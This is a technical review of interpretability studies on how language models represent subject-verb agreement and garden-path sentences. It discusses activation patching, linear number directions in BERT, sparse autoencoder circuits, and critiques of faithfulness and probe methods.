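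Language models could use the syntactic information that a probe finds even if probe scores correlate only weakly with accuracy. All 32 models could depend on some of this information and differ in accuracy for other reasons, just as every petrol car needs petrol but the amount in its tank doesn't predict its speed. Agarwal and colleagues write that their negative result "preempts" the question of whether models use the probed representations, but the result leaves that question open.

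Vigneaux and colleagues are more cautious, saying that nobody has yet proven that models use the syntactic information their probes detect. Correlations can't show whether models use it, so answering the question requires interventions.

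## Subject–verb agreement traced by intervention

BLiMP includes the pair "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" and "The guests who conceal every waiter donates". The verb has to agree with its subject, the plural "guests", so "donate" is correct. A model that uses the common shortcut of matching the verb to the nearest noun, the singular "waiter", will choose "donates". Linguists call "waiter" an attractor because it stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number.

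A model could also choose "donate" in this pair by copying the number of the first noun, "guests", or of the previous verb, "conceal", since both are plural. Sentences like "The bankers knew the officer smiles" rule out the first-noun shortcut, and "The guests that the waiter admires donate" rules out copying the previous verb.

### Errors with an intervening noun

*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) trained an LSTM, a type of network common before models like GPT-2, to predict whether the next verb in a Wikipedia sentence would be singular or plural. The network was wrong 0.83% of the time. But a version that saw only the common nouns was wrong 4.2% of the time, so most sentences require little grammar. The task was much harder when the sentence contained attractors, which are nouns between the subject and the verb that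 differ from the subject in number.

| Nouns between subject and verb | Errors with singular subjects | Errors with plural subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| The last one has the subject's number | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| The last one has the opposite number | 6.5% | 5.4% |

The nearest-noun shortcut would give the wrong answer for every sentence in the last row, so the network rarely followed it. However, this network was trained on examples labelled singular or plural. A large Google language model trained only to predict words was wrong in 28.5% of sentences with one attractor.

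In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Marvin and Linzen (2018) found that an LSTM language model chose the right verb in 94% of simple sentences but only 57% of those with a prepositional phrase after the subject. In sentences like "The author that the ministers like laughs", it scored 50%, compared with 85% for people. The separate results for singular and plural nouns show a clear pattern, even though the overall score is about what guessing would produce. The table converts the accuracies into the share of pairs in which the model chose the singular verb.

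| Subject | Noun in the relative clause | Network chose the singular verb | People chose the singular verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Singular | 83% | 96% |
| Plural | Singular | 82% | 23% |
| Singular | Plural | 51% | 90% |
| Plural | Plural | 50% | 20% |

Changing the subject's number moved the network's choices by one percentage point, while changing the nearer noun's number moved them by 32. The nearest noun and a general preference for singular verbs are enough to explain these results. Changing the subject's number moved people's choices by at least 70 points. However, Marvin and Linzen compared whole sentences, and they report that the network typically gave the grammatical verb the higher probability at the verb itself, so the words after it may have reversed some choices.

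The transformer, the newer architecture used in BERT and the GPT models, doesn't favour the subject rule by itself. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) describes transformers trained on sentences that fit both the subject rule and the nearest-noun rule. When the rules conflicted, as in "My newt near the elephants runs", the models tended to make the verb agree with the nearest noun.

*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that language models still have trouble with agreement in structures that people also find difficult, and suggests that the models may use specific patterns or heuristics instead of a general rule. But people make attraction errors even though they know the rule, so such errors alone don't show that a model lacks it.

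### Replacing one activation

Inside their LSTM, Linzen and colleagues found one unit that tracked the number of the main subject and another that tracked the number of the most recent noun. The network therefore had the information for both the rule and the shortcut. To find out which of the two determines the verb, researchers often use an intervention called activation patching:

1. Run the model on "The guests near the waiter" and record the probabilities of "donate" and "donates" as the next word.
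2. Run it on "The guest near the waiter" and save one activation, such as the one for "guest" in a middle layer.
3. Run the first prompt again, but replace the activation for "guests" in that layer with the saved one. The model computes everything after that point as usual.
4. Compare the new probabilities of the two verbs with the original ones.

These prompts differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. BLiMP's original sentence would be less suitable, because changing "guests" to "guest" also requires changing "conceal" to "conceals".

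The model's preference after a prompt x is

m(x) = log P(donate | x) − log P(donates | x)

and the effect of replacing the activation a with the saved value a′ is

effect = m(x, with a replaced by a′) − m(x)

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Run | P(donate) | P(donates) | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The guests near the waiter" | 0.020 | 0.002 | 2.30 |
| "The guest near the waiter" | 0.002 | 0.010 | −1.61 |
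| "The guests near the waiter", one activation replaced | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.69 |

The replacement lowers the preference from 2.30 to 0.69, a change of −1.61. Replacing the word itself lowers it by 3.91, so this activation accounts for 41% of the full effect. The preference is still for "donate", so information about the plural subject must also reach the verb by another route.

The effects of individual components may not add up to the total effect. If two components carry the same information and either is enough, replacing only one of them changes nothing. A researcher who tested them separately could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

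The same method can test whether the model uses the nearest-noun shortcut. The experimenter keeps "guests" and replaces the activation for "waiter" with one for "waiters". This swap should have no effect if the model follows the subject rule and the full effect if it follows the nearest noun.

### Neurons in GPT-2

*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to individual neurons in Transformer-XL, XLNet and five sizes of GPT-2. It used six sentence structures with 300 prompts each.

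Finlayson and colleagues first changed the subject's number in the prompt and measured how much the ratio of the two verbs' probabilities changed. Suppose the correct verb is 40 times as probable as the incorrect one, whether the subject is singular or plural. Swapping the subject then changes the ratio by a factor of 40 × 40 = 1,600. They subtract 1 from this factor, so the effect is 1,599. In GPT-2, average effects ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 when the subject came directly before the verb. Models with random weights showed almost no effect.

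Adding one or two adverbs before the verb increased the effect, but adding a phrase with another noun reduced it, so the reduction comes from the noun rather than the distance. In GPT-2 Medium, the correct verb also had a larger advantage when the other noun matched the subject in number. The subject's number affects GPT-2's choice of verb in these sentences, whereas a model that used only the nearest noun would not be affected by it, but the other noun still influences the choice.

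The sizes of these effects are hard to compare because a few extreme prompts can dominate an average of ratios. If the ratio changes by a factor of 100 in nine prompts and by a factor of 10,000 in the tenth, the average is 1,090. Averaging the logarithms of these factors would reduce this problem.

Finlayson and colleagues then replaced single neurons' activations and looked at the most influential 5% in each layer. When the subject was next to the verb, the effects grew towards the last layer. When even one adverb came between them, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. The researchers conclude that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL have two mechanisms for agreement, and that XLNet, which showed only the second pattern, has one.

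There is a simpler explanation if the replaced neurons are at the subject's position. GPT-2 predicts the verb from the activation of the last word before it. In the final layer, an earlier word's activation can no longer affect this prediction, so replacing the subject's neurons there must have zero effect unless the subject is that last word. XLNet makes its prediction at a separate position reserved for the missing word, so the effect would fall to zero even for a subject right next to the verb. The two patterns would then reflect where each model makes its prediction, and a single mechanism could produce both.

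### Reversing number in BERT

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, changed only the part of an activation that represents number. They trained a probe to distinguish singular from plural subjects in BERT's activations, removed the direction it used and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until they had eight directions, b₁ to b₈. If λⱼ is an activation's coordinate along direction bⱼ, the altered activation is

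h̃ = h − α × Σ λⱼ bⱼ

With α = 1, the coordinates become zero, which should erase the subject's grammatical number. With α = 2, they change sign (3 becomes −3), so the later layers should process a singular subject as plural.

The test sentences had a relative clause between the subject and the verb, as in "The author that the teachers admire is happy". The researchers hid the verb and compared the probabilities of "is" and "are". BERT chose correctly 91.7% of the time. After they altered every word's activations in layer 8, it chose incorrectly 84.6% of the time. If the intervention had only destroyed information about grammatical number, BERT should have chosen incorrectly about 50% of the time. The much higher error rate suggests that the intervention switched singular and plural.

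Altering only the subject's activation is a better test of the nearest-noun shortcut, because it leaves "teachers" unchanged. In sentences like this one, altering the subject in any layer from 0 to 6 reduced accuracy to nearly zero, meaning that BERT almost always chose the verb that agreed with the altered subject.

The result was different for "The author that admires the teachers is happy", where "admires" also shows that the subject is singular. Altering only the subject had no effect, nor did altering both "author" and "admires". Hao and Linzen conclude that BERT spreads information about the subject's number over several positions when it has more than one cue. BLiMP's sentence about the guests has the same structure, with "conceal" as the additional cue. Someone who altered only "guests" might see no change and wrongly conclude that the subject's number doesn't matter.

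By the upper layers, the information had moved to the position of the missing verb. When the researchers trained their probes there and altered layer 12, accuracy fell to 7.6%. They got similar results from 25 BERT models with different random initializations.

A weakness of the main results is their use of α = 5, which turns a coordinate of 3 into −12, reversing the grammatical number but also making the signal four times as strong as in the original activation. Smaller values of α gave the same qualitative pattern with weaker effects. To check for wider damage, Hao and Linzen applied the intervention to words other than nouns and verbs. BERT predicted those words as well as before, whereas the same kind of change along eight random directions increased perplexity by a factor of about 53. The intervention is therefore quite specific to grammatical number.

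### Features that carry number to the verb

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, traced subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They used sparse autoencoder features, which are components of an activation that are often easier to interpret than neurons. They estimated each feature's effect to find a circuit, a set of connected features that influence the choice of verb.

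To test a circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average values and measured how much of the model's preference remained:

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

Here m(nothing) is the preference when every component has its average value. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit reproduces the model's average preference. Across four types of sentence, fewer than 100 components explained most of the preference, but it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite fair, because some components in the smaller circuits are large error terms containing whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits made of neurons can be small too.

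The researchers examined in detail a circuit of 86 components for agreement across a relative clause. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote the matching verb forms. Others detect the boundaries of the phrase after the subject and help move the number information to the end of that phrase, where the model predicts the verb. This mechanism is close to what the subject rule requires.

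However, the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21. If the full model's preference were 4.0 and the preference with every component removed were 0, the circuit alone would produce a preference of 0.84. The circuit may be an important part of how the model chooses the verb, but most of the preference depends on components outside it.

### One mechanism or several

Marks and colleagues found that the circuits for agreement across relative clauses and across prepositional phrases share more than 85% of their features. They overlap less with the circuits for simple sentences and for verbs inside a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like". But the circuit for simple sentences contains many of the same features for detecting the number of nouns and promoting verb forms.

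The most likely explanation is that the model handles number in much the same way in all these sentences and uses an extra step to carry it past an intervening phrase. This would also fit the difference that Finlayson and colleagues found between adjacent and separated subjects. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) makes a similar claim about several types of agreement.

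*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) measures how much each attention head matters for agreement in different languages and correlates the results. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between words. A high correlation would show that the same heads matter in two languages, but those heads could still implement a different mechanism in each.

None of these results fully explains how a model identifies the subject. In Hao and Linzen's sentences, the main subject is always the first noun, so a model that simply matched the verb to the first noun would respond to the intervention in the same way as one that identified the subject. In "The athlete that the managers like", the subject of "like" is the second noun, but it is also the nearest. A model that handles both kinds of sentence can't rely only on the first noun or only on the nearest one.

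Attention heads may help select the noun that the verb agrees with. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) describes heads that attend strongly from the verb's position to the subject, although its author doesn't consider the analysis conclusive. Finlayson and colleagues found no consistent pattern when they intervened on GPT-2's attention heads.

### Newer models and misleading interventions

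*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) extends this work to larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. Changing activations along a single direction switched verbs in generated text between singular and plural, with little disruption elsewhere. But the method makes this change only when "is", "are", "was" or "were" is likely to come next, so the lack of disruption is partly due to this restriction rather than to how specific the direction is. The method also adjusts the strength of the change for each token. The result shows that the direction can control agreement, but not that the models normally use it to the same extent.

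An intervention can also appear successful because it has damaged the model. Suppose the probabilities of "donate" and "donates" change from 0.020 and 0.002 to 0.00001 and 0.0001. The preference m reverses exactly, from 2.30 to −2.30, but the model now assigns almost no probability to either form. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem with a score that rewards a change in the verb's number and penalises other changes. A good intervention should keep the total probability of the two forms about the same and shouldn't change which verb the model predicts.

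Even a clean reversal may come from a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) introduces a test for this, using prompts such as "The keys near the cabinet" with GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers add artificial pathways to a model, for example one that strongly drives a neuron with a large influence on the verb. They count a successful intervention as working through the wrong mechanism if the model's choice flips once they switch the pathways off. The test shows whether a method can detect such cases, but not how often they occur in ordinary models, because the researchers built the pathways themselves.

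Replacing an activation with one from a matching prompt is safer than strengthening a direction, because the model produced the new value. But the replacement can still create an unnatural combination, such as one layer representing the subject as singular after other components have already passed on the information that it is plural.

Trained interventions, like Hao and Linzen's, can also overfit their training sentences. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier studies for not testing well enough whether interventions work on different kinds of sentences. Hao and Linzen used one general template for both training and testing. A useful further test would be to apply their number directions to "The bankers knew the officer smiles". If BERT makes "smiles" agree with its subject, reversing the number of "officer" should change the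 form of that verb, while reversing the number of "bankers" should not.

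## Garden path sentences traced by intervention

In "The guests who conceal every waiter donate", grammar determines the form of the verb before the model reaches it. In the opening "After the politician signed the bill", grammar does not yet determine the role of "the bill". If the sentence continues with ", he left", the bill is what the politician signed. If it continues with "was forgotten", the bill is the subject of the main clause, and what the politician signed is unnamed. Readers usually expect the first reading and stumble over the second, so the version with "was forgotten" is called a garden path sentence.

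In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) looked for the internal features that determine which of two such continuations a model gives higher probability. They asked whether these features are grammatical, whether a model represents both readings at once, and what happens to the wrong reading later.

### One opening in three versions

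The researchers adapted 72 garden path sentences, 24 for each of three structures, and cut them off before the word that resolves the ambiguity. They then changed the verb to force one reading or the other.

| Ambiguous opening | Verb that forces the garden path reading | Verb that forces the other reading | Continuations compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| "After the politician signed the bill" | "rejected" | "arrived" | comma / "was" |
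| "The guitarist knew the song" | "wrote" | "said" | full stop / "was" |
| "The woman brought the mail" | "moved" | "shown" | full stop / "was" |

In the second row, "the song" is either the object of "knew" or the subject of a new clause, as in "The guitarist knew the song was too long". In the third row, either the woman brought the mail or someone brought it to her.

For the politician sentences, the score is

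m = P(was) − P(comma)

which is positive when the model favours the reading that readers don't expect. (The paper writes the difference the other way round, but the signs it reports for individual features fit this order.)

Only the versions whose verb forces one reading have a right answer. The comma is right after "rejected the bill", and only "was" can follow "arrived the bill". Both are fine after "signed the bill", so a preference there shows which reading the model favors but can't be correct or incorrect.

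Most of the results come from Pythia-70m, the very small model in which Marks and colleagues traced agreement. In all three structures, changing the verb shifted the model's probabilities in the right direction. When the opening was ambiguous, the model leaned towards the garden path reading for the politician and woman sentences, and towards the other reading for the guitarist sentences, which people also find easier.

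However, "arrived" only lowered the average preference for the comma to about zero. The verb affected the model's prediction, but the model didn't reliably choose the one grammatical continuation. Hanna and Mueller point out that such sentences are unnatural without a comma after the verb, and that models do prefer "was" when the comma is there.

### Two tokens for two readings

A single token's probability is only a rough measure of how probable a reading is. Suppose a model gives the comma a probability of 0.15, "was" 0.05, and a total of 0.12 to "is", "had", "would" and other verbs that also make the bill a subject. The score is 0.10 in favour of the garden path reading, although the other reading has more total probability (0.17 against 0.15).

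The woman sentences failed because both continuations were improbable. After "The woman shown the mail", Pythia's most probable next word was "to", which doesn't clearly distinguish the readings. The researchers dropped this structure from their main analyses.

The guitarist sentences may have a similar problem. Gemma-2-2b, the larger model in the study, gave the full stop a probability of about 0.000005 after these openings. That probability can't fairly measure how readily the model takes "the song" as an object, because "the song" is also the object in "The guitarist knew the song by heart", and that continuation doesn't count towards the full stop's probability.

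Hanna and Mueller reply that nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible continuations. In early runs they tried sets of tokens instead of single tokens, and the results didn't change. Comparing the three versions also helps, because a general bias toward commas would affect all of them. The change in m between "rejected" and "arrived" is therefore more informative than the sign of m after "signed".

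### Splitting an activation into features

A single neuron often responds to unrelated things. One neuron in BERT activates on sentences about historical dates, objects in containers and the meanings of songs. If such a neuron affects the choice between the comma and "was", we can't tell why from its activity.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of many possible components, of which only a few are present at a time. As *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains, the aim is for each active component to correspond to one understandable concept. For an activation x, the autoencoder computes

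f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The first line turns x into a list of feature values f. Each row of the grid Wₑ measures how well x matches one feature, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The second line uses f to build a copy of x, called x̂. Each column of W_d is the pattern that one feature contributes, and the b terms are constants.

Training pushes the autoencoder's reconstruction, x̂, towards the original activation, x, while penalising feature values above zero. Each autoencoder for Pythia-70m has 32,768 features, and most are zero for any given word. If only a "subject noun" feature (0.8) and an "object noun" feature (0.3) are active, x̂ is the bias b_d plus 0.8 times the subject feature's pattern and 0.3 times the object feature's pattern. An experimenter can switch off the subject feature by replacing 0.8 with 0 and recomputing x̂.

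### Estimating the effect of each feature

The exact way to find a feature's effect is to set it to zero, run the model again and see how much m changes. With 32,768 features in every autoencoder, that takes too many runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from the slope of m:

estimated effect = a × ∂m/∂a

Here a is the feature's value and ∂m/∂a is the rate at which m changes with a. One backward pass through the network, a calculation also used in training, gives this rate for every feature.

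The estimate is wrong when m doesn't change linearly with the feature's value. Suppose m rises by 0.4 as a feature goes from 0 to 1 and then stays level. If the feature's value is 2, switching it off lowers m by 0.4, but the estimated effect is zero because the slope at 2 is zero.

Hanna and Mueller therefore used a refinement from Marks and colleagues that averages the slope over about ten steps between zero and a. In the example, the slope is 0.4 at half of the steps and 0 at the other half. The average is 0.2, and multiplying it by 2 gives the correct 0.4. Hanna and Mueller kept every feature whose estimated effect exceeded 0.1 in either direction.

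### Syntactic features and word detectors

The resulting circuits had 65 features for the politician sentences and 155 for the guitarist sentences. The researchers labelled every feature by hand after looking at the texts where it was most active.

| Layer and number | Most active on | Relevance to the two readings |
|---|---|---|
| 4/14907 | Ends of subordinate clauses | The clause ends at "bill" in the garden path reading, at "signed" in the other |
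| 3/835 | Subjects of embedded clauses | "The song" as the subject of "was too long" |
| 4/8505 | Objects and nouns after prepositions | "The bill" or "the song" as an object |
| 0/8234 | The word "the" | None that is obvious |

The first three come from the upper half of the network, and their estimated effects match their labels. Subject detectors make "was" more likely and object detectors make it less likely, as one would hope.

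But most features in the circuits are word detectors in the lowest layers. A detector for "the" shifts the model's preference, even though "the" occurs in both readings and so shouldn't favour either. Other features were active on almost all text or had no recognisable pattern, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. They conclude that the model combines syntactic abstractions with spurious features, so a single preference can depend on both. Experiments that only measure accuracy, such as those with HANS, can reveal a heuristic when it fails but can't easily distinguish it from syntactic processing when both lead to the same answer.

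The evidence doesn't show that the word detectors are spurious. A model can't recognise "the bill" as an object without first registering "the" and "bill", and Hanna and Mueller explain in their appendix that the model couldn't do the task without such detectors. A detector for "the" is a heuristic if it directly makes a comma more likely, and a normal part of parsing if it does so by activating the object detector. The connections in the circuit could help distinguish these cases, but the researchers didn't test them by intervention.

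### Turning features up and down

To check the estimates, the researchers set groups of features by hand. In the politician sentences, they raised the subject detectors at "bill" to 2.0 and set the object detectors there to 0. They set the clause-end detectors to 2.0 at "signed" and to 0 at "bill". After these changes, Pythia's preference switched from the comma to "was". The opposite changes in the guitarist sentences switched it from "was" to the full stop. Changing equal numbers of random features had no effect.

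The same features also reversed the preferences in a larger benchmark of 7,952 politician-type and 7,948 guitarist-type sentences. This is good evidence that the features aren't specific to the 24 sentences of each type on which the researchers found them.

This result is weaker evidence that the labels are right. The researchers chose features with a large estimated effect, so it's unsurprising that those features moved the output more than random ones did. The sign of each estimate also predicted the direction of the change, whatever the feature was called. A better test of the label "subject noun" would be whether changing the feature affects something else that depends on subjects, such as verb agreement. The artificial value of 2.0 is also five to seven times the relevant features' average activation in ambiguous sentences, which was between 0.27 and 0.41.

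In Gemma-2-2b, whose features have much larger values, the researchers used a value of 100 instead of 2.0. The intervention reversed the preference in the politician sentences. In the guitarist sentences, the probability of "was" fell to one in a billion. The probability of the full stop rose 800-fold, from 0.000005 to 0.004, so the intervention did more than suppress "was". But more than 99% of the probability went to other words, and nobody knows which reading those words reflect.

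### Faithfulness of 0.20 and 3.48

Faithfulness compares a circuit's preference with the full model's, and the ideal score is 1. Here it is measured from a baseline with every feature switched off. In Pythia, the guitarist circuit scored 0.20 and the politician circuit scored 3.48.

A score far above 1 suggests that a circuit is missing parts, just as a score far below 1 does. Suppose that in the full model some features push m up by 5.0 and others pull it down by 4.0, for a net effect of 1.0. A circuit that contains 4.50 of the upward push but only 1.02 of the downward pull has a net effect of 3.48. Hanna and Mueller believe that their circuit lacks many features that pull towards the garden path reading.

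The way they calculate the score may exaggerate the problem. According to their formula, they compute the ratio for each sentence and then average the ratios. Sentences where the full model barely departs from the baseline can produce extreme ratios, and a few extreme values can dominate the average, as with Finlayson and colleagues' averages. Dividing the circuit's average effect by the model's average effect would avoid this.

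For this test, the researchers also added all features from the embeddings and the lowest layer to the circuits, because features that detect words occurring in only one sentence rarely pass the threshold. For Gemma, they added the features of three layers. Even so, Gemma's circuit for the politician sentences, with 182 features of its own, scored only 0.23, and its circuit for the guitarist sentences, with 179, scored only 0.07. A score close to 1 requires many hundreds of features in Pythia and over a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand.

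The researchers don't claim to have described the whole mechanism, and they say the most influential features are enough to answer their questions. They add that 0.20 is similar to the value Marks and colleagues reported for agreement.

Incomplete circuits are enough to answer some of the questions. We can show that syntactic features or word detectors affect the preference by finding a few and changing them. But we can't use the circuits to determine how much of the preference rests on syntax and how much on heuristics, because the hundreds of missing features could be mostly of either kind. Conclusions about what the model does not use are also unsafe.

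### Both readings at once

Psycholinguists have long argued about whether people follow one analysis of an unfinished sentence or several at once. Hanna and Mueller count a language model as considering both readings of an ambiguous opening if it activates features for both, such as subject and object detectors at the word "bill".

In both structures, more than half of the features for each reading were active on average. The two averages therefore add up to more than 100%, which couldn't happen if the model activated features for only one reading in each sentence. In at least some sentences, features for both readings must be active together.

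Joint activity might still mean that the detectors are imprecise. If the subject detectors also respond to "bill" after "rejected", where it can only be an object, their activity after "signed" isn't evidence of a second reading. The researchers report activations only for the ambiguous openings, so this possibility can't be ruled out.

They did compare ambiguous and unambiguous openings for their other measure, a probe that estimates whether "bill" depends on the verb. The probe gave some probability to both answers for ambiguous openings, but also for most of the unambiguous ones. It calculates probabilities with an exponential function, which never returns exactly zero. Giving both answers some probability therefore doesn't establish that the probabilities are more evenly divided when the sentence is ambiguous, which is the relevant test.

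The probe is more useful as a check on the features. When the researchers traced which features influenced the probe, they recovered 35% to 45% of the circuit's features in layers 3 and 4, which contain many of the syntactic features. Random selection would have recovered almost none. The information the probe uses therefore overlaps with the information that affects the model's next-word prediction, which earlier probing studies could not show.

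One might also look for parallel readings in behaviour. Language models are much less surprised by garden paths than people are, perhaps because they keep the right reading available. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, tested this idea with networks that build explicit parses, so that the researchers could set how many the network keeps. The probability of the next word is then

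P(word) = Σ P(word | parse) × P(parse)

Suppose "was" has a probability of 0.0005 if "the bill" is an object and 0.3 if it's a subject, and the network gives the subject parse a weight of 10%. The total probability of "was" is then about 0.03, a surprisal of 5 bits. A network that has dropped the subject parse gives "was" a probability of only 0.0005, a surprisal of 11 bits.

Networks limited to between two and ten parses showed larger garden path effects than those with up to 1,000, but the effects were still far smaller than in people. Earlier work on ordinary text suggests that each bit of surprisal adds about 2 milliseconds of reading time, so the extra 6 bits in the example would add about 12 milliseconds. People took over 300 milliseconds longer on one type of garden path. Even when Timkey and colleagues removed every parse with the correct reading, the predicted slowdown was still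 much too small. A small rise in a model's surprisal is therefore poor evidence that it was representing both readings.

### Representing an ambiguity and recognising it

A model may have features for both readings active without recognizing that the sentence is ambiguous. Hanna and Mueller make this distinction and leave the question of recognition to later work. The labelled prompts of DUST were meant to test recognition.

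Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, looked for signs that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters recognize ambiguous questions. These questions are grammatically clear but omit something, such as a date or place. Probes separated them from clear questions with 91% to 97% accuracy, and sometimes a single neuron was enough. In each model, the most important neuron was the same for two datasets. The researchers also report that changing these neurons made the models more likely to decline to answer.

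As in DUST, length could explain the success, because a clear question usually contains the date or place that the ambiguous one lacks. Zhang and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over all the question's tokens. If a neuron has a huge, nearly constant value at the first token and small values elsewhere, its average is roughly that value divided by the number of tokens. That average would track length almost perfectly on any dataset. Using pairs of equal length would rule out this explanation.

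### Questions after the sentence

People often keep part of the wrong reading of a garden path sentence. After reading "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", many say that the man hunted the deer. Psycholinguists disagree about whether readers recover by repairing their existing analysis or by reanalysing the sentence from scratch. Hanna and Mueller reasoned that a language model that repairs should reuse its earlier subject and object detectors when it answers a question about the sentence, while one that reanalyses should compute new syntactic features.

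Pythia always gave the same answer and scored 50%. Gemma correctly answered 83.3% of the questions about guitarist-type sentences and 70.9% of those about politician-type sentences. The researchers found a new circuit for choosing between "Yes" and "No" and calculated its overlap with the old one, defined as the number of shared features divided by the total number of distinct features in the two circuits. The overlap was 0% for the first type and 0.2% for the second. Many of the top features, such as those active on "Certainly" or "Of course", simply promoted one answer. Changing the old syntactic features had little effect on accuracy. The researchers conclude that Gemma neither repairs its original syntactic analysis nor builds a new one.

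The low faithfulness of Gemma's original circuits matters most here. They reproduced only 7% and 23% of the model's preference, so the comparison may have left out the features responsible for most of its analysis.

The score may also have obscured syntactic features. Each sentence had one question with the answer "Yes" and one with the answer "No", but the score was always P(Yes) − P(No). A feature that represents the deer as the subject should push towards "Yes" for "Did the deer run?" and towards "No" for "Did the man hunt the deer?". If the estimates average over both questions, these effects cancel out, leaving features that favour "Yes" or "No" regardless of the sentence. Using P(right answer) − P(wrong answer) would solve this.

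The results of removing features were less uniform than the conclusion suggests. Removing the ten strongest features from the guitarist or politician circuits changed accuracy by about four percentage points at most. But removing features from the structure that the researchers had otherwise dropped had a larger effect on politician-type questions. Accuracy rose from 70.9% to 79.2% without the features that promote the garden path reading and fell to 60.4% without those that oppose it. Both changes are in the direction expected if Gemma used these features, although the paper's text describes the second as an increase. With 48 questions, the changes amount to only four and five answers, too few to establish whether Gemma used them.

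Newer and larger models also struggle with such questions. In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) put the same questions to people and models. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 78% accuracy. People averaged 37% on questions about the tempting misreading. The noun's plausibility as an object affected people more than sentence structure did. For example, they made fewer mistakes when the man hunted and a child ran into the woods, since a child is an unlikely object of "hunted".

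A follow-up, *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025), tested seven difficult structures. GPT-5's accuracy averaged 46.8% on four types of garden path and 93.7% on the other structures. On sentences like the one about the deer, its accuracy rose from 32% at low reasoning effort to 87% at high effort.

The matched control doesn't support blaming the garden path for the low scores on the deer sentences. GPT-5 and o3 did even worse on "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", which has no garden path. A man who hunts near a deer is probably hunting it, and the sentence doesn't rule this out. Amouyal and colleagues accept that the accurate answer to whether the man hunted the deer is "not necessarily", yet they count "yes" as wrong. A model can therefore analyse the sentence correctly and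 still fail the question by making a reasonable guess.

### The abandoned analysis in larger models

An indirect measure avoids this difficulty. People who have just read a garden path sentence are slightly more likely to give the next verb an object, so the abandoned analysis still influences them. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, tested 24 open models with up to 70 billion parameters for the same effect. After the sentence about the deer, a model reads "While the nurse washed", and Ding compares two ways to go on:

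L = log P(the baby,) − log P(, the baby)

The higher L is, the more the model favours the baby as the object of "washed".

The missing comma in the first sentence could itself encourage a model to leave out the next one. Ding therefore used four versions of it, with "hunted" or "slept" and with or without a comma after the verb, and calculated

residue = (L after "hunted" − L after "slept", both without comma) − (the same difference with comma)

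"Sleep" can't take "the deer" as its object, so only "hunted" without a comma can lead to the wrong analysis. The residue was positive in all 22 models tested on the main set of sentences. It averaged 0.72, which roughly doubles the odds of an object and is 76% of the effect of a sentence in which the deer is the object. When Ding replaced "the deer" with "they", which can't be an object, a similar contrast still gave a residue of 0.47, so most of the residue depends on having a noun that could be an object.

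Models like these compute the activations for "the deer" before they reach "ran" and never revise them. When processing later words, a model can use these activations or those for "ran into the woods", which it computes once the mistake is apparent. To find out which are used, Ding took nine models and replaced each set of activations separately with those from the version with a comma. Replacing the activations for "the deer" reduced the residue to 37% of its original size on average, and left no detectable residue in the two largest models. Replacing those for "ran into the woods" barely reduced the residue.

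The activations for "ran into the woods" also lower the model's surprisal at another garden path. So both analyses remain available after the sentence ends, stored in the activations for different words. Hanna and Mueller's evidence for parallel readings concerned a single word before the ambiguity was resolved.

Ding's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model discards its first analysis, but it is consistent with the finding that Gemma's answers didn't depend on that analysis. In the ten models that could answer simple control questions, sentences with a larger residue didn't produce more wrong answers about the deer. An analysis can affect the next sentence without affecting the answer to a question, so neither test can replace the other.

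The experiments show where the abandoned analysis is in the model more clearly than they show how it is represented. A probe could tell from the activations for "the deer" whether it was a subject or an object, with at least 96% accuracy in seven models. But shifting the activations along the probe's direction reduced the residue more than random shifts in only three of the seven. Ding also chose the formula for the residue after seeing results from two models, though it then held up on sentences set aside to test it.
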